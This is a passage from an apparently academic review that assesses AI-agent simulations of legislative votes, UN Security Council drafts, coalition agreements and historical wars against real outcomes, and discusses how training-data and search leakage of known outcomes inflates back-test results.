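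Human players also face different pressures than governments do. A student who plays a foreign minister has no voters or coalition partners to answer to and loses nothing if the crisis ends in war. The experts in the Taiwan wargame knew far more about military matters, but the president they advised was imaginary, so they did not face a government's pressures either.

An agent may therefore disagree with the players because it is closer to what the real government would do, and a comparison with players alone would count that disagreement as an error. Three of Solopova and colleagues' exercises concerned live disputes between late 2025 and early 2026, and governments have since made real decisions in all of them. Where a government's decision matches an option on the menu, researchers could score the students' and the models' choices against it. They would need to score the same models that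 played the exercises, since newer ones may have learned what happened.

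## AI negotiations compared with what actually happened

Researchers can also leave out the human players and score AI agents against the historical record. Many of these studies predict votes, in which each actor only has to accept or reject a finished text. Simulating a negotiation is a different task, because the actors decide what goes into the text, what they trade for it and whether there will be a text at all. A program could correctly predict how every party would vote on any proposal and still fail to predict which proposal they would settle on.

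### Votes in the US House of Representatives

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) used AI agents to predict the votes of 432 members of the House in the Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. Each agent received one member's party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. It considered each bill in light of its own view of good policy, the wishes of the district and the position of the party leaders. Agents playing the Speaker, the party leaders and other members with a special interest in the bill voted first, and the rest saw those votes before deciding.

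With GPT-4o mini, the agents were right 91.8% of the time, while the best of five models trained on only 20% of the votes reached 86.5%. When the models were trained on 60% of the votes, the gap shrank, with the agents at 92.1% and the best trained model at 91.7%. The agents' advantage is that they need little data, which would help with newly elected members.

Li and colleagues compared their agents only with trained models, so it is unclear whether the agents would beat a simple rule that every member votes like the party's leader. If 60 of 100 votes were on uncontroversial bills that 95% of members supported, and on the other 40 the parties opposed each other and 95% of members followed their leader, the rule would be right 95% of the time, more often than the agents. Real votes may be harder to predict, but the researchers illustrated the agents' reasoning with a seemingly uncontroversial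 bill for a coin to mark the 250th anniversary of the Marine Corps. Party cues probably matter a lot, because removing the step in which leaders vote first cut accuracy to 80.7%, while removing the information about districts lowered it by less than a point.

### Votes in the UN Security Council

A researcher can work out the simple baseline for the United Nations. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected Security Council drafts, votes and speeches from 1994 to 2024. A draft passes if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. Language models read a draft, then either cast one country's vote or predicted whether it would pass.

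Of the 17,430 votes in the data, 17,020 were in favor and only 16 against. Even China and the United States both voted yes on 1,058 of the 1,162 drafts.

| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| One country's vote | 92.2% | about 97% |
| Whether the draft passes | 96.8% | about 95% |

GPT-4o predicted votes less accurately than always answering yes would have. The comparison is a little unfair, because always answering yes misses the cases a diplomat would worry about, which are failed drafts and votes other than yes. Liang and colleagues therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each possible answer. Always answering yes then scores 33% on votes, which have three possible answers, and 50% on adoption, which has two. GPT-4o scored 68% on votes and 82% on adoption. (The main results table swaps the two tasks' scores, but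 the appendix lists them correctly.) The published rates imply that GPT-4o flagged 35 of the 53 test drafts that failed and raised 14 false alarms, so it has real skill at predicting which drafts will fail.

Balanced accuracy depends heavily on a few votes when one answer is so rare. If eight of the 16 votes against were in the test set, each would be worth four points of the score. GPT-4o also did worse on drafts by Western countries and their allies (54%) than on other drafts (69%). Countries often disagree on drafts by Western governments. Russia, for example, voted against or abstained on 68 American drafts.

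In another task, no single answer was nearly always right. The models played the country that wrote a draft and had to pick its real co-sponsor from a short list. GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time from two candidates and 46% from five, compared with 50% and 20% for random picks. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o can identify which countries work together.

Members rarely vote against a draft, partly because the members that write it consult the others behind closed doors before the vote. A government that expects a veto may never put its draft to a vote. The difficult bargaining has ended, or failed, before these data begin, so a program that predicts the votes has not reproduced the bargaining.

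Vote prediction can still help check the parts of a negotiation simulation. An agent that cannot tell which finished drafts China would oppose is unlikely to bargain like China. Researchers should score contested votes separately so that easy ones do not hide errors.

### Predicting what goes into a coalition agreement

Moghimifar and colleagues used a simulation to predict the content of coalition agreements. They studied six two-party coalitions formed between 2011 and 2013 in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal. GPT-4 labelled each of 18,759 manifesto statements as fully included in the real agreement, partly included or left out, and the simulation had to predict the label. The labels were 13% fully included, 45% partly included and 41% left out.

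The two AI agents in each negotiation had up to three rounds per statement. They could reword the statement, support it, oppose it, or drop an earlier objection to one of the other party's statements in return for support. Between stages, the program gave the agents feedback on their performance, including how closely their results matched the real agreement, which is a form of leakage.

The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the program is right when it predicts that label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so a program gains little by always predicting the most common one. The table gives the average macro F1 over the twelve parties, and every version uses GPT-3.5.

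| Method | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Agents with set moves and feedback | 46.5 |
| Agents negotiating freely | 46.3 |
| One question to the model per statement, no negotiation | 45.7 |
| Random labels in the right proportions | about 33 |

All three methods beat random labels, but the full simulation beat a single question by less than one point on average, and did better for only seven of the twelve parties. Moghimifar and colleagues conclude that the single question does worse because it cannot capture how one step of a negotiation affects the next. Such a small difference hardly supports that explanation, especially since only the agents received feedback based on the real outcome.

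Newer models might gain more from negotiating. The simulation also left out the parties' seats and their other possible partners. But comparing the negotiation with a single question takes almost no effort, and anyone simulating a negotiation today could do the same.

### A simulated Flemish coalition agreement

The simulation of the 2019 Flemish government talks by Van Mulders and colleagues produced an entire agreement, which made it harder to score. They used another language model, Qwen3.6, to check every policy measure in the simulated text. It traced each measure back through the parties' opening statements to their manifestos, then compared it with the real agreement and marked it as present, partly present or absent. Over three runs, Qwen3.6 graded 2,629 measures.

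| Origin of the measure | Share of measures | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from one party's manifesto | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Weakened version of a manifesto promise | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Combination of several parties' promises | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| In an opening statement but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
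| All measures | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

The researchers found that 45.8% of measures were present or partly present, which they describe as notable fidelity. Most of these were only partly present, usually because the simulation found the right commitment but gave it a made-up budget, deadline or institution.

Each measure also scored one point if it was present and half a point if it was partly present. Measures that came from a manifesto averaged 0.32, and the others averaged 0.16. A researcher can trace where measures came from before the real talks end, so someone simulating an ongoing negotiation could discard the invented measures and expect the rest to be more reliable.

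This result is weaker evidence that the simulated bargaining resembled the real bargaining. The politicians who wrote the real agreement belonged to the parties that wrote the manifestos, so any method that sticks to the manifestos should do better than one that invents policies. Van Mulders and colleagues did not test the simplest such method, which is to copy every promise from the three manifestos without any negotiation. In the six coalitions of Moghimifar and colleagues, manifesto statements would score 0.36 by the same formula, compared with 0.28 for the whole simulated Flemish agreement. The two figures come from different countries and different AI graders, and two-party coalitions may have more room for each party's promises. Copying might therefore do worse in Flanders, but the published results do not show whether the simulation beats it.

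Combined promises scored slightly higher than promises kept from one party, 0.365 against 0.333. If real, this difference would suggest that the simulated compromises added something. But it is only about one and a half standard errors even if every measure is treated as an independent case, and the measures are not independent because they all come from simulations of one negotiation.

Scores also varied by topic, from a high of 0.49 for education to a low of 0.15 for finance and budget, where only 1.1% of the measures were present in the real agreement. Coalition partners often fight over money, as in the Belgian talks of 2024, so the simulation was least accurate on the kind of topic where a forecast would be most useful.

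### Who won the simulated talks

The researchers measured each party's influence by giving it three points for each promise kept intact, two for each weakened promise and one for each share in a combined promise.

| Party | Share of simulated influence | Share of the coalition's seats |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

It is unclear what these shares should match. If influence followed seats, N-VA should have had half. But a majority in the 124-member Flemish parliament takes 63 seats, and no two of these parties had that many together. Each could have brought the coalition down by leaving, which is an argument for equal thirds. The simulated shares lie between these two splits, slightly closer to equal thirds.

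The better comparison would be with each party's influence in the real talks. The researchers could have used the same program to trace the real agreement back to the manifestos and scored each party the same way. Until somebody does this, the 40% applies only to the simulation.

N-VA's first place is also partly due to the researchers' choice of a mediator trained on N-VA's manifesto. They chose it partly because it respected the larger party's bargaining power, so N-VA's lead is as much a result of calibration as a finding, though they may well have been right that the ordinary model they tried first was unrealistic. N-VA was both the largest party and the mediator, and the three runs can't separate the effects of these two advantages. Van Mulders and colleagues suggest trying other mediators next, as well as versions with untrained models or plain instructions.

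### Grading a simulated text against a real one

Checking simulated measures against the real agreement gives precision, the share of simulated measures that appear in the agreement, but not recall, the share of the agreement's measures that the simulation predicted. If a real agreement contains 500 measures and a simulation produces 50, of which 25 are in the agreement, precision is 50% and recall is 5%. A program can raise its precision by producing only safe, vague promises, so a researcher should check in both directions and report both numbers.

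Scoring should also distinguish simulated proposals that are absent from the real agreement from those that contradict it. In one simulated agreement, the parties strengthened Unia, Belgium's equality body, while the real agreement wound down its role. Van Mulders and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme counts this only as absent. For someone using the forecast, predicting the opposite of what happened is a much worse mistake than proposing something that never came up.

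The AI grader can make mistakes too. The Flemish researchers graded each run twice and found that the share of measures marked present differed by at most 0.3 points, but this shows only that the grader is consistent. If it missed 5% of the measures that were present and wrongly accepted 5% of the others, an observed rate of 9.9% would mean a true rate of about 5.4%. Nearly half of the apparent successes would then be errors, because most measures are not in the agreement.

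People who know Flemish politics could check a sample of the grader's judgments. If they agree with the grader about 80% of the time, 200 measures would be enough to estimate that rate to within six percentage points. They should not know which measures came from a manifesto, since they might judge those more generously. In the Flemish study, the same AI model traced where the measures came from and compared them with the real agreement. If it judged oddly worded measures harshly in both steps, it would have created part of the link between a measure's origin and its success.

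The baselines deserve the same grading as the simulation. Besides the copied manifestos, there are three cheap ones:

- The parties' opening statements. If they match the real agreement as well as the final text does, the four rounds of simulated talks added nothing.
- The previous coalition agreement. The same three parties had governed Flanders since 2014, and governments often continue their own policies.
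- The manifesto of a party that stayed in opposition. Some promises appear in almost every manifesto, and this baseline reveals how many matches come from them.

For issues with a numerical answer, such as the size of a budget cut, the compromise formula would work better than any comparison of texts.

### Replaying wars and crises

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) simulated the outbreak of both world wars and the Warring States period in ancient China. Each AI agent played a country under a disguised name, with a profile of the country's leadership, army, resources, history, policies and public morale. After a trigger, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the agents could mobilize, declare war, propose alliances or treaties, send messages or wait. A second agent checked each country's moves for basic errors, such as accepting an alliance that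 nobody had offered.

The team ran each simulation seven times and compared the situation after six rounds with facts from Wikipedia. For alliances, they measured how closely the simulated camps of countries matched the historical ones. For declarations of war and mobilizations, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If there were five declarations in history and six in the simulation, and four match, the score is 4/7, or 57%. The table gives the average scores for GPT-4, the best of the three models.

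| Period | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 77.8 | 54.6 | 92.1 |
| Second World War | 73.7 | 45.9 | 75.5 |
| Warring States | 78.3 | not scored | 100 |

The mobilization scores are less impressive when compared with those of a program that always mobilizes every country. That program would also score 100 for the Warring States period, in which every country mobilized, and 87.5 for the First World War, in which seven of the eight simulated countries did.

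The team compared the simulations with events up to 4 August 1914, but their reference list of declarations also leaves out Britain's declaration of war on Germany, which came that day. Britain declared war on Germany in one of the seven GPT-4 runs, and the omission would have lowered that run's Jaccard score.

World war broke out in every run, with every model, even after the team retrained GPT-3.5 on an invented history in which 1914 stayed peaceful. They take this as a sign that the model was not simply recalling events, but it may instead tend to produce war whatever the circumstances. GPT-3.5's wars often made no sense, and in one example Serbia fought the United States. A simulation that always ends in war is right about 1914 but would also predict war in the many crises that diplomats settled. The team's three cases were all wars, so their test could not reveal this problem.

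The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 has the opposite problem, since it ended peacefully. *From Script to Stage* (2025), one of several works that use the crisis, uses it for its rich data, clear timeline and known outcome, but these qualities also make it more likely that a model was trained on accounts of what happened. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a language model playing the two sides proposed up to four moves in turn, and the program worked backward from the estimated payoffs to find each side's best choices. Of 60 runs, 93% ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did, though a program that always chose peace would have matched the real outcome in every run.

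Testing a simulation only on crises that led to war, or only on crises that didn't, can't show whether it distinguishes the two. A researcher should run the same simulation, with the same instructions, on crises that led to war and on similar crises that didn't, and check whether it produces war more often for the crises that led to war. If war breaks out in 70% of runs for those crises and 65% for the others, the simulation barely distinguishes them, however realistic the individual runs look.

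*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a crisis over Greenland and compares the agents' behavior with that of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. To make the comparison, it matches the agents' eight possible actions to categories in the International Crisis Behavior dataset. Using many disputes avoids relying on one famous crisis. But a quarrel between allies over Greenland may have little in common with those disputes, and the results depend on how the researchers match the actions to the categories.

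### Trade, climate and legislative talks

Simulations of other kinds of talks mostly haven't been compared with real outcomes. *TradeWar* (2026) presents its trade negotiations as a stylized testbed that does not predict real ones. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) builds games from climate policy position papers written by people playing countries in an exercise. The agents' demands are therefore realistic but are not those of actual governments, so comparing the results with a real climate agreement would mean little.

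Legislatures offer better material because they often publish both the first draft and the final text. Arnold, Cross and colleagues propose having AI agents negotiate and vote on European Parliament committee documents over several rounds, then comparing the result with the text the committee adopted. They want to simulate negotiations because the minutes of closed ones often stay secret for decades.

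The obvious baseline for this design is the unchanged draft. If a committee rewrites 20% of a document, a program that copies the draft gets 80% of the text right without simulating any negotiation. The researchers would therefore have to score the rewritten passages separately and count the passages that the agents changed but the committee left alone. They could also check whether the agents identify which passages would be contested, since that would help a negotiator even if the agents got the new wording wrong.

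## Testing without letting the AI recall the outcome

The simulations of past votes, coalition talks and wars replayed events that the language model may have read about in training. When agents playing the powers of 1914 go to war, they may be responding to the situation in their briefing or repeating history from the training data. Researchers can't tell which from a back-test (a test on a past case whose outcome is known) unless they control leakage, the model's exposure to the outcome in training.

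### How the outcome gets in

The most obvious way for an AI to know the outcome is from training text that describes it, even if that text never mentions the test. A 2025 article about Prime Minister De Wever's pension plans, for example, would reveal who won the Belgian talks. Knowledge of later events can also change how a model interprets earlier text. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A reader at the time might have called its tone optimistic, but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may call it negative. An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake when judging whether a rival's threat to leave the talks is serious.

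Web search can also reveal the outcome to the AI. Researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 393 forecasting questions with known answers. At least one page from Google's date-limited search revealed the answer for 41% of the questions. For DuckDuckGo it was 55%. One page was a database of missile launches, first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. Another was an old article with a sidebar of recent headlines. A third was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025, which revealed that there had been no war because it didn't list one.

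They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions and scored it with the yes-or-no form of the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The model scored 0.24 without any documents, 0.24 with only clean pages and 0.11 with pages that strongly leaked the outcome. A developer who saw only the last score would wrongly conclude that search had greatly improved the model's forecasting.

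Researchers can also leak the outcome when they write the case. Someone who writes about the Belgian talks in 2026 will tend to dwell on pensions and taxes, because disputes over them nearly ended the talks. Even the choice of question can give the answer away, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls logical leakage. If a researcher in 2026 asks whether a country will form a government before 2030 and can already score the answer, the government must have formed, so the answer is yes. The paper proposes keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked at the time of the evaluation.

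The last route is tuning. A designer who tries enough versions of a simulation will find one that produces the known result by luck, and designers tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) first reported that their method for filtering out memorized stock forecasts improved returns relative to risk by 49%. An audit prompted by peer review found that they had charged trading costs to the rival methods but not to their own, and treated dates three weeks apart as consecutive days. When they corrected these and a third error, the improvement disappeared, and they withdrew the claim.

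### What finance has measured

Finance offers the best measurements of leakage because markets produce thousands of dated numbers that researchers can check a model's recall against. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for figures from before and after that date, usually without context.

| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Closing level of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
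| The same, given the two previous days' levels | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction of the index, given the two previous days' levels | 80.8% correct | 54.4% correct |
| US unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Year of a day's front-page headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |

The second row appears to show no change at the cutoff, because yesterday's level is a good guess for today's. The third row, from the same test, shows accuracy falling almost to that of a coin toss. A researcher can therefore miss leakage by choosing a measure on which a trivial guess does well.

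Telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 did not help. For 98% of the later quarters before its training cutoff, it still judged correctly whether economic growth had exceeded 2.5%, compared with 40% of the few quarters after the cutoff. Newer models have the same problem. *MemTrial* (2026), which tests AI systems that manage investments, found that every model it probed could recall market returns from before the model's cutoff but hardly any from after it.

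Recall also inflates the results of AI agents that act on what they predict. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading systems, all running on GPT-4o, in a half-year period in 2021, well inside the model's training data, and another in late 2024, after the training data ended. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%. But the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by how much returns fluctuate, was 51% lower in the second period for the best system and 62% lower for the worst.

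Some of that fall may not be leakage, since a strategy can do worse in a new period for other reasons. Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, ran a similar comparison on five technology stocks and included trading rules, which have no memory of outcomes. The rules' performance relative to holding the stocks changed by −11 to +10 percentage points between the two periods. The three ordinary language models fell by 15 to 22 points, more than any rule, but a fall of ten points could have been chance.

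Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, object more fundamentally to comparing scores before and after a cutoff. Models can be expected to do better on events near their cutoff because their background knowledge is fresher. To show this, Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, the pattern researchers usually interpret as leakage.

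They then planted leakage by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. At the date where the planted documents stopped, that copy's score worsened abruptly by 0.052, and the other's by only 0.012. A sudden worsening at the cutoff is therefore better evidence of leakage than a general decline.

Their calculations also show why a little leakage distorts a test so much. Suppose a forecast made without any memory of the outcome gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The gain is largest when the outcome was a surprise. In the copy with planted outcomes, it was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth. Leakage therefore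 helps most in cases like famous upsets, which a researcher might choose because they seem like the hardest test of a simulation.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers and found that only 27% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

### Famous endings

Political cases contain few numbers that a model could reproduce to the decimal, so recall is harder to prove. A crisis may have only two or three possible endings, and researchers can't repeat the test on 8,000 trading days as they can with market data.

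Recall is probably also a bigger problem for the best-known cases. GPT-4o remembered prominent stocks and recent years better than others, and more has been written about the Cuban Missile Crisis than about most stocks. A model should be less likely to remember the individual clauses of the 2019 Flemish agreement, which Van Mulders and colleagues tried to reproduce, than which parties signed it.

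A researcher can test whether the model remembers each case by asking it, without any briefing, how the talks ended. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also measures the probability that the model assigns to its recalled answer, then checks whether forecasts are more accurate where that probability is high. A researcher with 40 past negotiations could do the same for a simulation. If the simulation succeeds only on negotiations whose endings the model can recall, it has probably not predicted anything. Success on the other negotiations is less conclusive, because the model might recall their endings if the question were worded differently.

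### Using only cases from after the cutoff

The simplest way to prevent recall is to test the model on events that happened after its training data end. GPT-4o's data stop eight months before the Belgian election of June 2024, so the version that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested could not have learned the result in training. Such a test would use an old and comparatively weak model, though, and anyone testing the latest model has only a few months of events to choose from.

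Developers' stated cutoffs are also unreliable. In an audit of six models from 2026, reported in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than stated. An error in that direction doesn't help a model recall the outcome, but Kong and colleagues cite models that gave details of events after their stated cutoff. The release date of the exact model version is a safer boundary. The version matters because companies can update a hosted model without changing its name.

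Testing on events after a model's training cutoff keeps it from recalling the outcome, but it can still find the outcome through search. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026), three models with date-limited search answered questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and 17 to 19% of the reasoning behind their forecasts still came from later information, all of it through the search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defenses: a date filter on the search, a second model that checks the results for leaks, limits on the dates that other tools can return, and a block on websites that publish the answers. Agents in a simulated negotiation rarely need live search, so it is easier to give them a fixed set of documents saved before the talks ended.

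Some researchers report their main result on old cases and add a few recent ones as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such a check proves little. Suppose a simulation is right in 80% of old cases but would be right in only 60% if it couldn't recall the outcomes. With 15 recent cases, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. If there are enough recent cases to be informative, the accuracy on those cases should be the main result.

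### Hiding names and dates

Green disguised Syria as Midistan so that his students would not recognize the dispute over the Euphrates. It is harder to disguise a case from a language model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a company's statement to investors with the names, places, dates and numbers removed, and the model correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also identified the company in every disguised statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A model would soon recognize Belgium from a briefing that described a 150-seat parliament, two language communities and a nationalist party from one of them in first place, even with every name changed.

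*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) disguises cases more thoroughly. Its forecasting questions come from five real events, including an American tariff dispute and a conflict between the United States and Iran. The team replaced all names, moved all dates by the same number of days, and asked three AI models to identify each event. They rejected the event if any model named it, and changed the text and tried again if a model guessed only the type of event. Putting the real names and dates back improved the accuracy of the probabilities by only 1 point out of 100. This may mean that memory played little part, but the gain would also be small if the models could recall something from the disguised version.

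*MemTrial* found signs of the second possibility. It hid the dates and had GPT-4.1 mini draft a portfolio without the system's separate memory component. This portfolio beat an equal split of the money by 0.13 percentage points per month before the model's cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards.

Disguising the actors also removes information that the simulation needs. For example, a party's reputation for leaving governments affects bargaining, but if the party has an invented name, the model can't use that reputation unless the briefing describes it.

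Changing the facts can be more informative than hiding them. Li and colleagues removed important news or replaced prices with random ones, then checked whether their trading systems changed their predictions. The worst system kept 82% of its predictions and the best kept 69%. For the Belgian talks, a researcher could move 20 seats from De Wever's party to a rival and rerun the simulation. If the same five parties still formed a government under De Wever in most runs, the agents would probably not be responding to the seat counts.

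### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text written before 2024 can't recall an event of 2024. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models each trained only on text published up to a certain year. Trading on their forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. At least 54 to 62% of the unrestricted models' apparent skill was therefore real. Some of the rest may be real too, since a restricted model can do worse because it has had less training.

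In Benhenda's comparison, three date-limited models did about as well in the later period as in the earlier one, and the largest did best. The models are commercial products, so outsiders have to trust the company about what data they were trained on.

No one can afford to train a leading model for each year in which a negotiation took place. Results from a weaker model would also apply only to that model, so researchers would learn little from them about how well simulations work when the newest models play every party.

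### Detecting and filtering leaked claims

Zhang and colleagues built TimeSPEC, a system that checks a model's reasoning before accepting its forecast. It splits the reasoning into single claims, searches for when each became public, discards any that became public too late, looks for replacements, and forecasts from the claims that remain. To measure leakage, they estimated how much each claim moved the forecast and calculated the share due to late claims. The table shows their results for the model Qwen3.5-35B on 1,942 questions that resolved before its cutoff. Accuracy is 100 minus the Brier score as a percentage.

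| Method | Share of reasoning that leaked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 80.5 |
| Model also reviews its own claims | 1.6% | 79.9 |
| Date-limited search, no checking | 13.1% | 85.4 |
| Search and checking (TimeSPEC) | 1.8% | 83.9 |

TimeSPEC removes most of the leaks that search brings in, but it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. It is less clear whether it stops the model from using its memory of the outcome. When the model reviewed its own claims, the share that were leaked fell by more than two thirds and accuracy hardly changed. The leaked claims may not have mattered much, or the model's memory may still have guided the forecast after they were removed, since a filter can catch only what the model writes down. AI agents in a negotiation write down even less of what they remember, because an agent that offers a concession rarely has to justify it with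 dated facts.

Another approach is to look for statistical signs that a model was trained on a text. Roy and colleagues tested five such methods on seven small models. After adjusting for general differences between the models, they found that the methods did no better than chance.

### Registering the forecast before the event

An AI can't recall an outcome that nobody knows yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) has models estimate economic figures before the government publishes them, and several public benchmarks ask AI systems about future events. To register a simulation, researchers post a dated file in a public archive before the outcome is known. The file has to contain the questions, the rules for deciding the answers, the briefings, the exact model version and the forecasts. Researchers also have to commit to publishing every forecast, because otherwise only the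 successful ones will become known, as happened with the wargames that later seemed prophetic.

Testing a simulation on events that haven't happened yet is slow. Belgium took 239 days to form a government, and by the time a researcher had collected a few dozen such cases, the model would be long out of date. Back-tests on past events are still useful for finding faults quickly, such as a simulation that never produces a breakdown. Archived forecasts can help detect leakage in these back-tests. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with real-time forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had left in a public archive, which served as a leak-free baseline. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts dropped abruptly by 0.078 on the Brier score at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. They found no significant jump for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1 or Kimi K2.6, though their test would have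 missed small leaks.

### A fair prospective test

A prospective test needs many open questions. If one method's Brier score is better than another's by 0.05 on average, and the gap varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting the difference reliably takes about 200 independent cases. Thirty countries that each vote every four years produce only 15 government formations in two years. The researcher can ask several questions about each formation, such as which parties join, who leads and whether any party walks out, but the answers are related, so ten questions count as fewer than ten independent cases. Adding trade talks, strikes and sanctions decisions would help more.

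The probabilities should come from repeated runs, under rules fixed in advance. If coalition A appears in 60 of 100 runs, its probability is 60%. Too few runs add error even if the simulation is perfect. When the true chances are 60, 30 and 10%, this error adds an expected 0.54 divided by the number of runs to the Brier score (summed over all outcomes). That is 0.054 with ten runs, or about two fifths of the correct forecast's lead over equal guesses, and 0.005 with 100 runs. The rules also have to cover runs that crash and outcomes that never appear. One option for missing outcomes is to add one imaginary run for each listed outcome, so that none gets a probability of zero.

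The score should be proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but the average absolute gap between the probability and the result is not, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance can expect a gap of 0.48 by reporting 60% and 0.40 by reporting 100%. Wang and colleagues used a version of the absolute gap in *SocietyBench*, although their models ranked the same under proper scores.

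The simulation's forecasts should then be compared with three others, made for the same questions and the same date. The first comes from a simple rule, such as predicting a minimal winning coalition or no change, with probabilities taken from how often the rule was right in the past. The second comes from people. Prediction markets and forecasting websites provide human forecasts cheaply for well-known events, and a few country specialists could cover the rest. The third comes from the same AI model, given the same briefing and asked directly for the probabilities.

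### Simulating the talks or asking the model

The most revealing comparison is with asking the same model directly for a forecast, because the two methods share almost everything, including training data, briefing and blind spots. The main difference is that the simulation's agents talk to each other. If the simulation forecasts better, the interaction has probably helped. If the two do equally well, asking directly is the faster way to get the same accuracy. Green and Armstrong's work on role thinking made a similar comparison with people, and interaction seemed to matter a great deal.

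Averaging many answers often improves a forecast by itself, so a researcher who runs the simulation 100 times should also ask the direct question 100 times and average the replies. In a back-test, leakage can affect both methods, but the effects cancel out only partly, since a direct question about the outcome may lead the model to recall it more easily than a role does. That could make the simulation look less useful than it is, which is another reason to use open questions.

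*SocietyBench* comes close to this test. Wang and colleagues asked six models for probabilities and dates at 25 points in each of their five events. They also tested three systems built on one of the six, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. One planned before answering, one had several agents debate, and one, MiroFish, forecast by simulating a social network of AI agents. Doubao alone scored 63.4 out of 100, and none of the three systems beat it. Trivial guesses score about 50. The best single model, GPT-5.5, scored 75.0, so choosing a better model helped more than using any of the three systems.

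This is evidence against one kind of simulation, tested on five events with one underlying model. MiroFish simulates a public reacting to the news, and simulations of a few parties bargaining over a deal may perform differently. The closest evidence on bargaining is Moghimifar and colleagues' study of coalition agreements, in which simulating the full negotiation barely beat asking a single question.

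*Bias Cascade* (2026) compares the scores of direct judgments and simulations on social science experiments. Eight models judge directly what effect an experiment would have, and agents running on the same models then simulate 30 such experiments. In some versions, the agents also receive the model's direct judgment. This variation would be useful for negotiations too, because if agents do no better after receiving a good forecast, they are probably losing the information somewhere in the conversation.

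Agents in a simulation can forecast better for reasons other than their interaction. In *FutureSim* (2026), copies of DeepSeek V3.2 that could see the group's combined forecast were slightly more accurate than copies working alone. But they were already ahead on their first forecasts, before they had seen anything from the others. *FutureSim* suggests that telling them they were competing may have been enough to produce this early lead. A comparison between a simulation and a direct question should therefore include a third version, in which the agents receive the same roles and instructions but never see each other's messages.
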